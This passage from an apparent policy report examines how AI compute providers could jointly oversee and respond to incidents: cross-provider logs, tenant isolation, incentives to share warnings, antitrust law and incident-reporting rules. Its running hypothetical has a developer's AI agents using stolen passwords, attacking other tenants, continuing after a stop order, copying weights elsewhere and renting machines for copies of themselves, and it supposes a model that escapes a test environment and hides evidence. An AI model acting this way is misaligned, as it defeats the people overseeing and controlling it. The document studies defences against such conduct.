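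Mismatched **clocks** can cause similar confusion. Suppose an agent finds a password at B and uses it at C 30 seconds later, but B's clock is 40 seconds fast. The combined records would show the login at C 10 seconds before the discovery at B, and investigators might look for the leak in the wrong place. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, recipients timestamp the hashes when they arrive. If one auditor received hashes from all three providers, it could timestamp them all with its own clock, leaving only small errors from differences in transmission time.

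NIST's draft covers these problems mainly from the customer's side. According to Coker, NIST called for central visibility, consistent policy enforcement, and more automation and standardisation. A developer that collected all its providers' records in one place would see its own systems more clearly. Joint oversight would also need a copy of those records outside the developer's control, because the developer's agents or staff might be under investigation.

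Providers that don't compare records could also miss the size of a run. Heim and colleagues argued that developers would find it hard to avoid a compute threshold by splitting a run across providers, because they would need more than ten providers if the threshold were set just above current models. This assumes a new model needs about ten times the threshold. In the earlier example, D's run was less than twice the threshold, so three providers were enough.

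### Weak separation between tenants

A provider also needs to keep its tenants apart. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested the security of neoclouds for ClusterMAX, its rating of AI cloud companies. Nanos and colleagues extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers, checking for software with publicly known flaws and for unsafe settings. They also interviewed providers and customers about the design of their systems.

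The testers could see information about other tenants on some shared systems. They also broke out of the compartments meant to separate tenants on a shared server and could read other tenants' data. In the worst case, a chain of flaws let one tenant run code in another's environment, which the testers demonstrated with two of their own accounts. The exposed information came from organisations including banks, universities, AI developers and a national intelligence agency.

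The testers found no new software flaws. Some of the flaws they used had been public for more than three years, so the affected providers could have fixed them earlier. Nanos and colleagues reported every finding to the affected provider, and within 90 days they had either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix themselves. When some providers responded slowly or were hostile, the testers told customers and investors. An AI developer would therefore benefit from requiring regular outside tests in its contract.

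The title refers to "most" neoclouds, but the published list groups failures by type and usually doesn't give the number of providers affected, so readers can't calculate what share of the 25 had weak separation between tenants. It also doesn't name the providers with serious flaws, so a developer can't tell whether its own supplier was among them. The sample consists of neoclouds that gave SemiAnalysis a cluster to test, and companies that refused might be worse. The sample provides no direct evidence about Amazon, Google or Microsoft. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this industry, so it has a commercial reason to attract attention, although the providers' fixes support its findings.

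Weak separation between tenants probably matters less for a frontier training run that has whole machines to itself, but such a run may still share networks, storage or management systems with others. Weak separation also matters for smaller jobs in the same project. If D's agents at B could reach another tenant, B might have to handle a control incident and a privacy breach at the same time.

### Customer privacy and the provider's power

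Misconfigured monitoring dashboards were among the systems that exposed tenants' information in the SemiAnalysis tests. Extra monitoring could therefore weaken security unless the provider collects only the data it needs and limits who can see it.

Measurements can be sensitive even if they don't include code or data. C could use power and network traffic, as well as chip-hours, to tell when D starts a large run. Power and network traffic might also reveal how efficiently D uses its chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some measurements might reveal details about a customer's data. They want the terms of service to state clearly what the provider collects and how it may use the information. C's terms should also bar it from sharing the measurements with the staff who develop its own models.

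Monitoring serving puts individual users at greater risk than monitoring training. A developer's training run contains mainly company secrets, and European data-protection law restricts the use of data about companies less than data about people. The network-tap designs require someone to store users' requests and the model's answers so that an auditor can check them later. The auditor may see only hashes, but the stored originals could attract thieves and government demands. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that providers report to the authorities only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

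Monitoring also gives a provider a reason to interfere. If C's classifier wrongly identified one of D's jobs as an undeclared training run, C could slow or stop it and claim to be following the rules. Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules on when a provider may restrict compute, and an appeals process. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect D from C, but waiting for approval would be dangerous if D's agents were attacking another tenant. The contract could let C isolate the affected machines immediately for a short, fixed period and require outside approval to keep them isolated for longer.

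A provider that trains models on its own chips, as Meta does, may prefer to overlook its own violations. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections in such cases, because the company would otherwise be verifying its own declarations.

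## Sharing between competing firms

Good monitoring at provider B protects provider C only if B tells C what it finds. A warning would take staff time, reveal a weakness in B's security and help a competitor, so B has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

### A game of reporting and silence

Suppose providers A and B each discover one incident a month. A provider that reports its incident loses *c*, which covers staff time, embarrassment and lost customers. The other provider gains *b*, because it can then block the same attack. The table uses the illustrative values *b* = 3 and *c* = 2. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

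| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Staying silent leaves A better off by 2 than reporting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay silent in a single round and get nothing, although each would have gained 1 if both had reported.

Repeated dealings can change this. Let δ be the weight a provider gives to the next round, so that a payoff of 1 next month is worth δ today. The weight is lower if managers are impatient or if the dealings may soon end. Suppose each provider reports until the other fails to, and then stays silent for good. If A always reports, its payoffs add up to:

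(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) ÷ (1 − δ)

If A goes silent now, it gets *b* this month and nothing afterwards. Reporting is at least as good when (b − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ c ÷ b

With the numbers in the table, δ must be at least 2/3. A neutral centre that passed on warnings without the reporter's name could remove much of the embarrassment. If that cut *c* to 0.5, the minimum δ would fall to 1/6. Providers with a δ of 0.5, perhaps because either might soon leave the market, would share through the centre but not under their own names.

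Hiding names has a drawback, because A can stop cooperating with a silent partner only if it notices the silence. If A notices with probability *q*, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ c ÷ (c + q(b − c))

With *c* at 0.5 and only a 10% chance of detection, the minimum is 2/3 again, so anonymity has brought no benefit. The centre therefore needs to know who reported, even if the members don't. If an investigation later showed that B had known about an attack and kept quiet, the centre could suspend B's access to other members' warnings.

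Sharing is also harder to sustain when one provider finds more incidents than the other. If A finds three incidents for every one that B finds, A's monthly cost is 3*c* and its benefit is *b*. At a cost of 2 per report, sharing is never worthwhile for A, however patient it is. At a cost of 0.5, it is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/2. Large providers have more tenants and probably find more incidents, so they may need another reason to take part, such as a reporting duty in their contracts with developers.

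### Two economic models of security sharing

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled what happens to security budgets when firms share security information. In their model, a firm's protection depends on its own spending and on what it learns from the other firm's spending. Suppose firms A and B would each spend 10 without sharing, and the information each receives is worth a quarter of the other's spending. Each could then spend 8 and still have protection worth 8 + 2 = 10.

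Sharing can therefore make the same level of security cheaper, but the final level may rise or fall depending on how much the firms cut their security budgets. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn also found that, without some reward or penalty, each firm would try to use the other's information without sharing its own, which is the same temptation as in the game above.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, firms compete on price and choose how much security information to share and how much to invest in security. A firm that did more of one had reason to do more of the other. Sharing was also more valuable to larger firms and to firms whose products were close substitutes.

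That is surprising, because one would expect the closest rivals to share least. It depends on how customers react. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, better security attracts customers and can ease the pressure to cut prices. But if developer D would move its work to C as soon as B admitted a break-in, B would lose more business by reporting when competition is fiercer. Which effect is stronger for AI compute is an empirical question, and both models predate this market by about two decades.

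### When a rival holds the compute

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has examined how much cloud companies learn about the AI developers they supply. Its staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report draws on information that the FTC ordered the five companies to provide.

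They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue, along with varying rights to be consulted, exercise control or demand exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. Some agreements also gave the cloud company access to the developer's intellectual property or to data on its performance and finances.

The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute and skilled staff, and could make switching providers more expensive. A cloud company could also learn sensitive technical and business information that its competitors lack. The staff described these as possible effects and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Their report came out more than a year before Anthropic began renting from SpaceX. Still, it shows that Amazon may learn such information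 through contracts even though it has no votes or board seat at Anthropic.

In the example, C both supplies D and competes with it, so C has conflicting incentives when D's agents cause an incident. C might stay quiet to avoid losing D's rent, but it could also gain customers by publicising or exaggerating the incident. Investigating would also give C a reason to ask for D's transcripts, which might reveal research methods.

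Fixed reporting rules would limit both temptations. C's security staff could send the centre a standard set of facts by a set deadline, without first consulting the managers who sell its models. D could send transcripts only to the centre, whose investigators then could not work for any member. A shared evaluation contractor has a milder form of this conflict, because it owes confidentiality to every client.

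### What existing sharing schemes receive

Since 1998 the US government has encouraged industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, send warnings to their centre, which can remove the sender's name before passing them on. An ISAC is a real-world version of the neutral centre in the game.

Membership figures are a poor guide to how well these centres work, because a member can read everyone else's warnings and send none. Centres rarely publish how many reports each member contributes. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal system through which companies and agencies exchange signs of attacks. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found in 2024 that the number of indicators participants shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The main reason was that the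 system, despite its many participants, had depended heavily on one federal agency, which stopped contributing.

A large volume of shared data can also contain little new information. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and colleagues (2022) studied a volunteer group of over 4,000 members that formed during the COVID-19 pandemic to share suspicious web addresses. The group mostly collected addresses from existing industry sources, but among those related to the pandemic, its original focus, only about a quarter were already known to the abuse-detection services the researchers checked. A centre for AI providers might likewise be most useful for warnings that no general security service collects, such as signs that one developer's agents are active at several sites.

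The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for AI developers that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make models unsafe, threats to models and their users, and dangerous new capabilities. The agreement focuses on risks to public safety and national security, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

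Four of these six companies also supply large amounts of compute or run their own sites, so the agreement includes some of the firms that joint oversight would need. But it covers models more than machines. Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog, the outside companies that the July 2026 incident is known to have affected, were not among its signatories in 2025. B and C would need a channel open to compute providers that don't develop frontier models.

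It is hard to judge how well the agreement has worked without knowing how many warnings were sent, who sent them, how quickly they arrived and what the recipients did. A list of signatories doesn't include this information. The published timeline of the Hugging Face incident records no warning through the Forum, although one could have been sent and not recorded there.

### Peer inspection at nuclear power stations

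Nuclear power companies inspect each other as well as sharing warnings. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they recognised the fault in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning did not reach operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open there in March 1979, staff made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

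The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Every company that runs a US nuclear power station belongs to it. INPO collects and distributes reports of faults. It also inspects each station about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The teams check records and watch people at work. INPO gives each plant a score from 1 to 5, which it keeps from the public, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare.

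Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why the companies accepted this. The title refers to the risk they shared that another serious accident at any plant could have closed plants everywhere. Most were also regional monopolies at the time, so they had little chance of taking customers from a company that was criticised. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the inspection scores into account when setting premiums.

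Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a severe letter about the company's management, and its two most senior executives soon left. The commission's power to close a plant gave INPO's private criticism much more force.

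AI compute providers meet some of these conditions. A severe incident at one could bring restrictions on all, and they use many of the same chips and software, so the others may learn from a fault at one site. But they compete directly for customers, and a provider may expect a rival's incident to hurt that rival more than the industry. They also have no common insurer, and no specialised regulator that can close a cluster. Inspectors from one provider would also learn a lot about how a competitor runs its machines. A closer copy of INPO would use inspectors from neutral organisations, show each provider its own scores and how they compare with the average, and make regular inspection a condition of insurance or of large contracts.

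### What competition law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the parties' reasons. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

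Warning competitors about an attack does not restrict prices or output. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and differs from information on prices or business plans. Joint oversight would go further, and its parts carry different antitrust risks. The risk ratings below are inferred from general antitrust rules and could change with the details of an arrangement.

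| What A, B and C agree to do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about stolen passwords, flaws and suspicious addresses | Low | The information is technical and serves security |
| Use the same incident categories, log formats and clocks | Low | Each still decides what to sell and at what price |
| See each other's figures for D's chip-hours | Moderate | The figures could reveal capacity, customers and plans |
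| Cut off D together | High | A joint refusal to deal can be an illegal boycott, especially as C competes with D |
| Limit how much compute they sell for training | Very high | This restricts output directly |

Until 2023, companies could rely on a "safety zone" for exchanging data. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, it applied if a third party managed the exchange and the data were at least three months old. At least five companies had to take part, none with more than 25% of the market, and it had to be impossible to identify an individual company's figures. The safety zone began as guidance for health care, but other industries came to treat it as the standard. The Justice Department withdrew it in 2023 as "overly permissive".

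The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has asked the agencies to restore and extend the zone. Its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argue that sharing should be presumed lawful if the information is old enough, combined across companies and of no strategic use. This would help with annual incident statistics, but it wouldn't help B warn C about a password within the hour or cover a daily ledger for D, which has only three providers. Companies whose exchanges fell outside the old zone lacked advance assurance, but those exchanges were not necessarily illegal.

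Showing each provider only its own entries in the ledger would also avoid most of the antitrust risk. Each provider could reserve the right to decide alone whether to cut off D after receiving a warning. If all three happened to suspend D within minutes of each other, each would want a record of its own reasons.

Some joint projects can also get limited protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can reduce the damages they might owe. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, laws like this give only partial protection to agreements about the pace of AI development. A joint laboratory for testing monitoring tools would fit the Act far better than such an agreement.

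European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that brings improvements, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Providers with sites in several countries would have to satisfy both systems.

### The 2015 law on sharing threat data

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies stronger protection when they share signs of a cyberattack. It exempts them from antitrust liability for disclosing cybersecurity information to each other, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It also protects trade secrets in shared information and limits how federal agencies may use that information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) adds that companies relied on the Act to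 share information without fear of costly lawsuits.

The Act remained in force after September 2026, but only through 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed until Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026, and on 3 February President Trump signed an extension through 30 September. Congress then included another extension in a temporary spending bill, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* confirms the December date.

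The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035. A vote to begin debate on the Senate's version failed in July, 50 to 46, because of disputes unrelated to information sharing. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has separately held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech.

The Act's lapse in autumn 2025 appears to have had a limited effect on actual sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protection, as it soon did, so the six-week lapse is weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended permanently. In July 2026, industry associations told House leaders that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and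 patch flaws. The associations were lobbying for renewal, but Federal News Network reports that they said the administration shared this view.

The Act would cover only part of what AI providers need to share. B could probably tell C about a stolen password, a flaw in shared software or an address that D's agents used in an attack. Protection is less certain for sharing information about a control incident outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments. The Act expressly does not permit boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive planning, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to suspend D or a message that D was about to start a larger training run.

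### Coordinated pausing as a test case

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposal for "coordinated pausing" (2023) tests the limits of competition law because it asks rival developers to stop work. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sets out its five steps:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
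3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that D's model can break out of a sealed test environment and hide the evidence. D stops training, and C, after receiving notice of the result, stops training its own similar model. The notice would protect the public from the same danger in C's model, but C would lose time and revenue because of a test on a competitor's product.

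The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. If D announces the result and C decides on its own to pause, perhaps under public pressure, Felstead sees little risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement. If C and D sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an output restriction and hold it illegal *per se*. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but D's failed test would still stop C's work.

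An effective pause needs commitments, notices, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, all of which are also evidence of an agreement. If a provider used power readings to confirm that one firm had stopped training, the pause would be more credible to that firm's competitor, but the provider would also create a record that someone could use in court.

The companies would argue that the pause was for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI more leniently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market.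 But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

The legal risk of an agreement also depends on its wording and structure. Holland & Knight distinguish an agreement to slow development from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. They describe a checkpoint as another option, in which a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer continued. A checkpoint restricts output less than a fixed pause because a well-prepared company can proceed. It still limits when competitors may develop a product, and would need legal advice or government support.

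The Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty by explaining when they would apply the rule of reason. They withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing it. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, because a company that stops training when the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. A voluntary promise does not offer the same protection, even when made at the White House, as six companies did in their September 2026 accord.

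Antitrust is a weaker objection to joint incident response than to joint pausing, because firms A, B and C can warn each other, preserve logs and isolate attacking machines without agreeing to sell or develop less.

### Calls for a coordinated pace in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026), an AFP report, says the company wanted major developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules they could verify. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, another company would take the lead.

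The calls grew after the Hugging Face incident, and some came from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and said the companies were underinvesting in safety. Benton planned to work on independent evaluations instead.

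*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 12 September with a three-step plan. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, and Elon Musk of SpaceX expressed support.

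Amodei and Altman differed on whether the law was an obstacle. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned antitrust waivers in a footnote. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. They may both have been right, since a company can admit evaluators on its own but risks violating antitrust law if it agrees with rivals on how fast to develop models.

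On 30 November the two companies published new plans within hours of each other. The table draws on Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Own measures | Delays the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January; waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September; promises to publish a regular measure of model ability |
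| Proposed rule for all | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors; no training or release above certain capability thresholds without matching safety | A limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve |
| Enforcement | A government agency and licensed auditors | Not explained |

Because each company chose its own measures, the measures avoid the antitrust problem but have limited effects on anyone else. Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects during the delay, which will recover some of the lost time. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that cautious companies don't lose out. In the reporting game, a common standard would reduce the disadvantage of being cautious by holding rivals to the same requirements.

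The measures would also be hard to compare. OpenAI proposes measuring a model's ability by perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that developers calculate perplexity differently. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute limits, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values and would leave an agency to set them. Compute providers would have a larger role in enforcing compute limits than in enforcing capability thresholds.

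In the blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi, who supports much of Amodei's plan, argues that the companies are not giving evaluators full employee-like access because they still have intellectual property to protect. If companies limit what neutral evaluators can see, they will be at least as careful with inspectors from a rival provider.

### Whether joint rules favour incumbents

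Critics see these proposals as an attempt by the largest companies to protect their position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the strategy as raising rivals' costs, with Anthropic accepting a burden and then asking governments to impose it on its competitors. It also applies Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle observed that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had support from preachers, who thought drinking immoral, and from illegal sellers, who profited from the bans.

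The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the compliance costs. It also questions the evaluators' independence, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator paid that much might hesitate to publish a report that would damage its client, whatever the client's intentions.

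The newspaper article *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (Il Foglio, 2026) is also critical of the proposals, but it separates Amodei's promises from his demands. It considers the commitment to embedded evaluators credible because Anthropic has to spend money and give up confidentiality to keep it. It argues that common standards and limits on progress deserve more suspicion because they would also bind competitors. The article asks whether better isolation of tests, quick incident reports and full liability for negligence would be enough to prevent another Hugging Face incident, without any agreement on pace.

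Amodei's November proposal answers part of the charge. Following its rules would not protect frontier companies from lawsuits over harm they cause, and states could set stricter rules in most areas. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, which would spare a new company while it is small, but the burden would begin when it came close enough to the frontier to threaten Anthropic or OpenAI.

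People also disagree about whether the public campaign resembles regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulation. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it, and after a draft bill that the company had promoted leaked in October 2026, critics cited it as further evidence. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replied that real capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. His argument is about how the rules are made, and rules that companies propose openly could still favour them.

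The most likely advantage for incumbent compute providers is that they can cover fixed costs more easily. Amazon could easily pay for staff to answer a coordinating centre's alerts at night, while a neocloud with one site might struggle to. If developers rented only from members of the centre, expensive membership would push small providers out of the market. Published entry requirements, fees based on chip-hours and a free basic warning service would reduce that risk. Small providers would also need votes on the centre's rules, because the largest members might otherwise set requirements that only they could meet.

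## Duties on compute providers: proposals, laws and official guidance

A company that rents out AI chips has few legal duties concerning the models its customers train on them. The new laws on frontier AI apply to developers. Cybersecurity laws do apply to large cloud companies, but lawmakers wrote them to address hacking and breakdowns. Several proposals would give compute providers a larger role, and US agencies have published voluntary guidance that mentions these providers.

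### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that supply AI compute. It would apply only to customers whose total use passes a threshold, and would work like this:

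1. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into operations and follows the running total.
2. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects its registration details and the names of its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it.
3. The provider checks these details against government registries. It also asks for a general description of the project and, where relevant, who is subletting the compute.
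4. It watches for changes, such as an order too large for the stated project, or usage that looks like training when the customer said it would be serving users.
5. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. A profile might include unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models normally need.
6. It keeps records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

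Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, then reviewing it regularly. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Developer D's run uses more than that at each of its three providers, so all of them would have to check D. If the government raised the threshold to 10²⁶, none of them would have to, because the run exceeds that figure only when the compute from all three is added together.

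Customers could split AI training across compute providers to stay under a reporting threshold, just as some bank customers split payments to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim propose letting providers share information to catch this, with protection for customers' privacy, and they asked the government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allows.

These checks establish who D is but not what its agents are doing. D would probably pass easily if it were a well-known American company. The checks could still help in an emergency if they gave B someone to call. The proposed list includes directors' home addresses but not a contact who answers at night, which would be easy to add.

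The scheme might also hinder an AI agent that tried to rent machines for copies of itself. Egan and Heim mention this possibility in a footnote and want providers to confirm that every such customer is a real legal entity. An agent using a real customer's stolen account would pass this check.

Egan and Heim considered including companies that train models on their own chips but left the question for further research.

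### The US draft rule on foreign training runs

The US government tried to turn part of this idea into law. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department published a draft rule covering both duties. It would have given cloud companies 15 days to report a training run and required them to make their foreign resellers follow the same rules.

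The 2023 order's interim definition covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a cluster would need 100,000 chips to reach that peak. D's run exceeds the operations threshold, but it uses only 30,000 chips at A and 60,000 across all three providers, so it would have fallen outside the definition even if D were foreign. The draft rule left the final technical conditions to later notices, which could have closed this gap.

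The Commerce Department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on training runs, but not the 2021 order that called for identity checks. The rule appears to have remained a draft since. The most similar later measure is the export rule of November 2026, which can count computing power across linked data centres, but it too concerns foreign customers. None of these measures would have covered an American developer that split a training run among three American providers.

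California came closer to regulating domestic compute when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such duties.

### A shared playbook and federal proposals

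*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to outline an incident playbook for AI models already in use. A playbook is a set of instructions, written before an incident, that states who does what. Developers would prepare, monitor their models, act when something went wrong and then review what had happened. Their options include blocking a user, limiting how often people can use a model, removing some of its abilities and shutting it down.

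In one fictional case, a developer lets customers send more requests per hour, and some customers use the extra capacity to run agents that steal trade secrets. The security team follows its playbook and restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already listed as critical, such as emergency services. It then alerts customers, government agencies and industry partners. Several months later, after adding better controls, it raises the limit again.

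O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach, including secure channels for communication. Their main framework is for developers, though an appendix treats compute as another point at which to oversee models in use. Extending the playbook to compute providers would require answering questions that a developer working alone never faces. Suppose D orders its agents to stop but a copy at B keeps running. The playbook could allow B to isolate the machines at the request of D's security team, and specify who at D may make that request and which evidence B must save first. D's other providers would need the same instructions, or staff at C might refuse a request that staff at B had carried out within minutes.

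O'Brien and colleagues assume in their framework that the developer still controls access to the model. If an agent had copied the weights to a machine that D didn't rent, D could no longer restrict the copy, and only the company running that machine could stop the copy.

The break-in at Hugging Face prompted a second set of proposals, aimed mainly at government. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds*, an August commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, that the incident exposed deep flaws in the labs' security and in government oversight of AI. A summary of the commentary, published under the same title by Observatorio Global UDLAP at a Mexican university, calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing and stronger evaluation requirements, though some of this may be the university's own conclusion. At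 a CSIS event on the failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents.

A month later, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that the duty to report include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommended that regulators specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. Both measures would help a provider that found an unknown agent on its machines. To encourage early and honest reports, GovAI suggested trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose.

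Such proposals focus on developers, which is reasonable because developers build the agents and can read their transcripts. But if a developer hasn't noticed an incident, the first useful report might have to come from a compute provider.

### Who must report incidents

Slides from the May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning and prevention. For example, B shares information when it warns C about a stolen password. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Most of the laws in the table concern only reporting.

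| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Is a provider that isn't the developer covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state, through a new office in its financial regulator | 72 hours | No |
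| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large companies in 18 sectors, including cloud and data centres | The national cybersecurity team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Yes |
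| EU DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Their financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | No, but supervisors oversee some providers directly |
| US CIRCIA, once its final rule applies | Companies in critical infrastructure | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Probably, if large |

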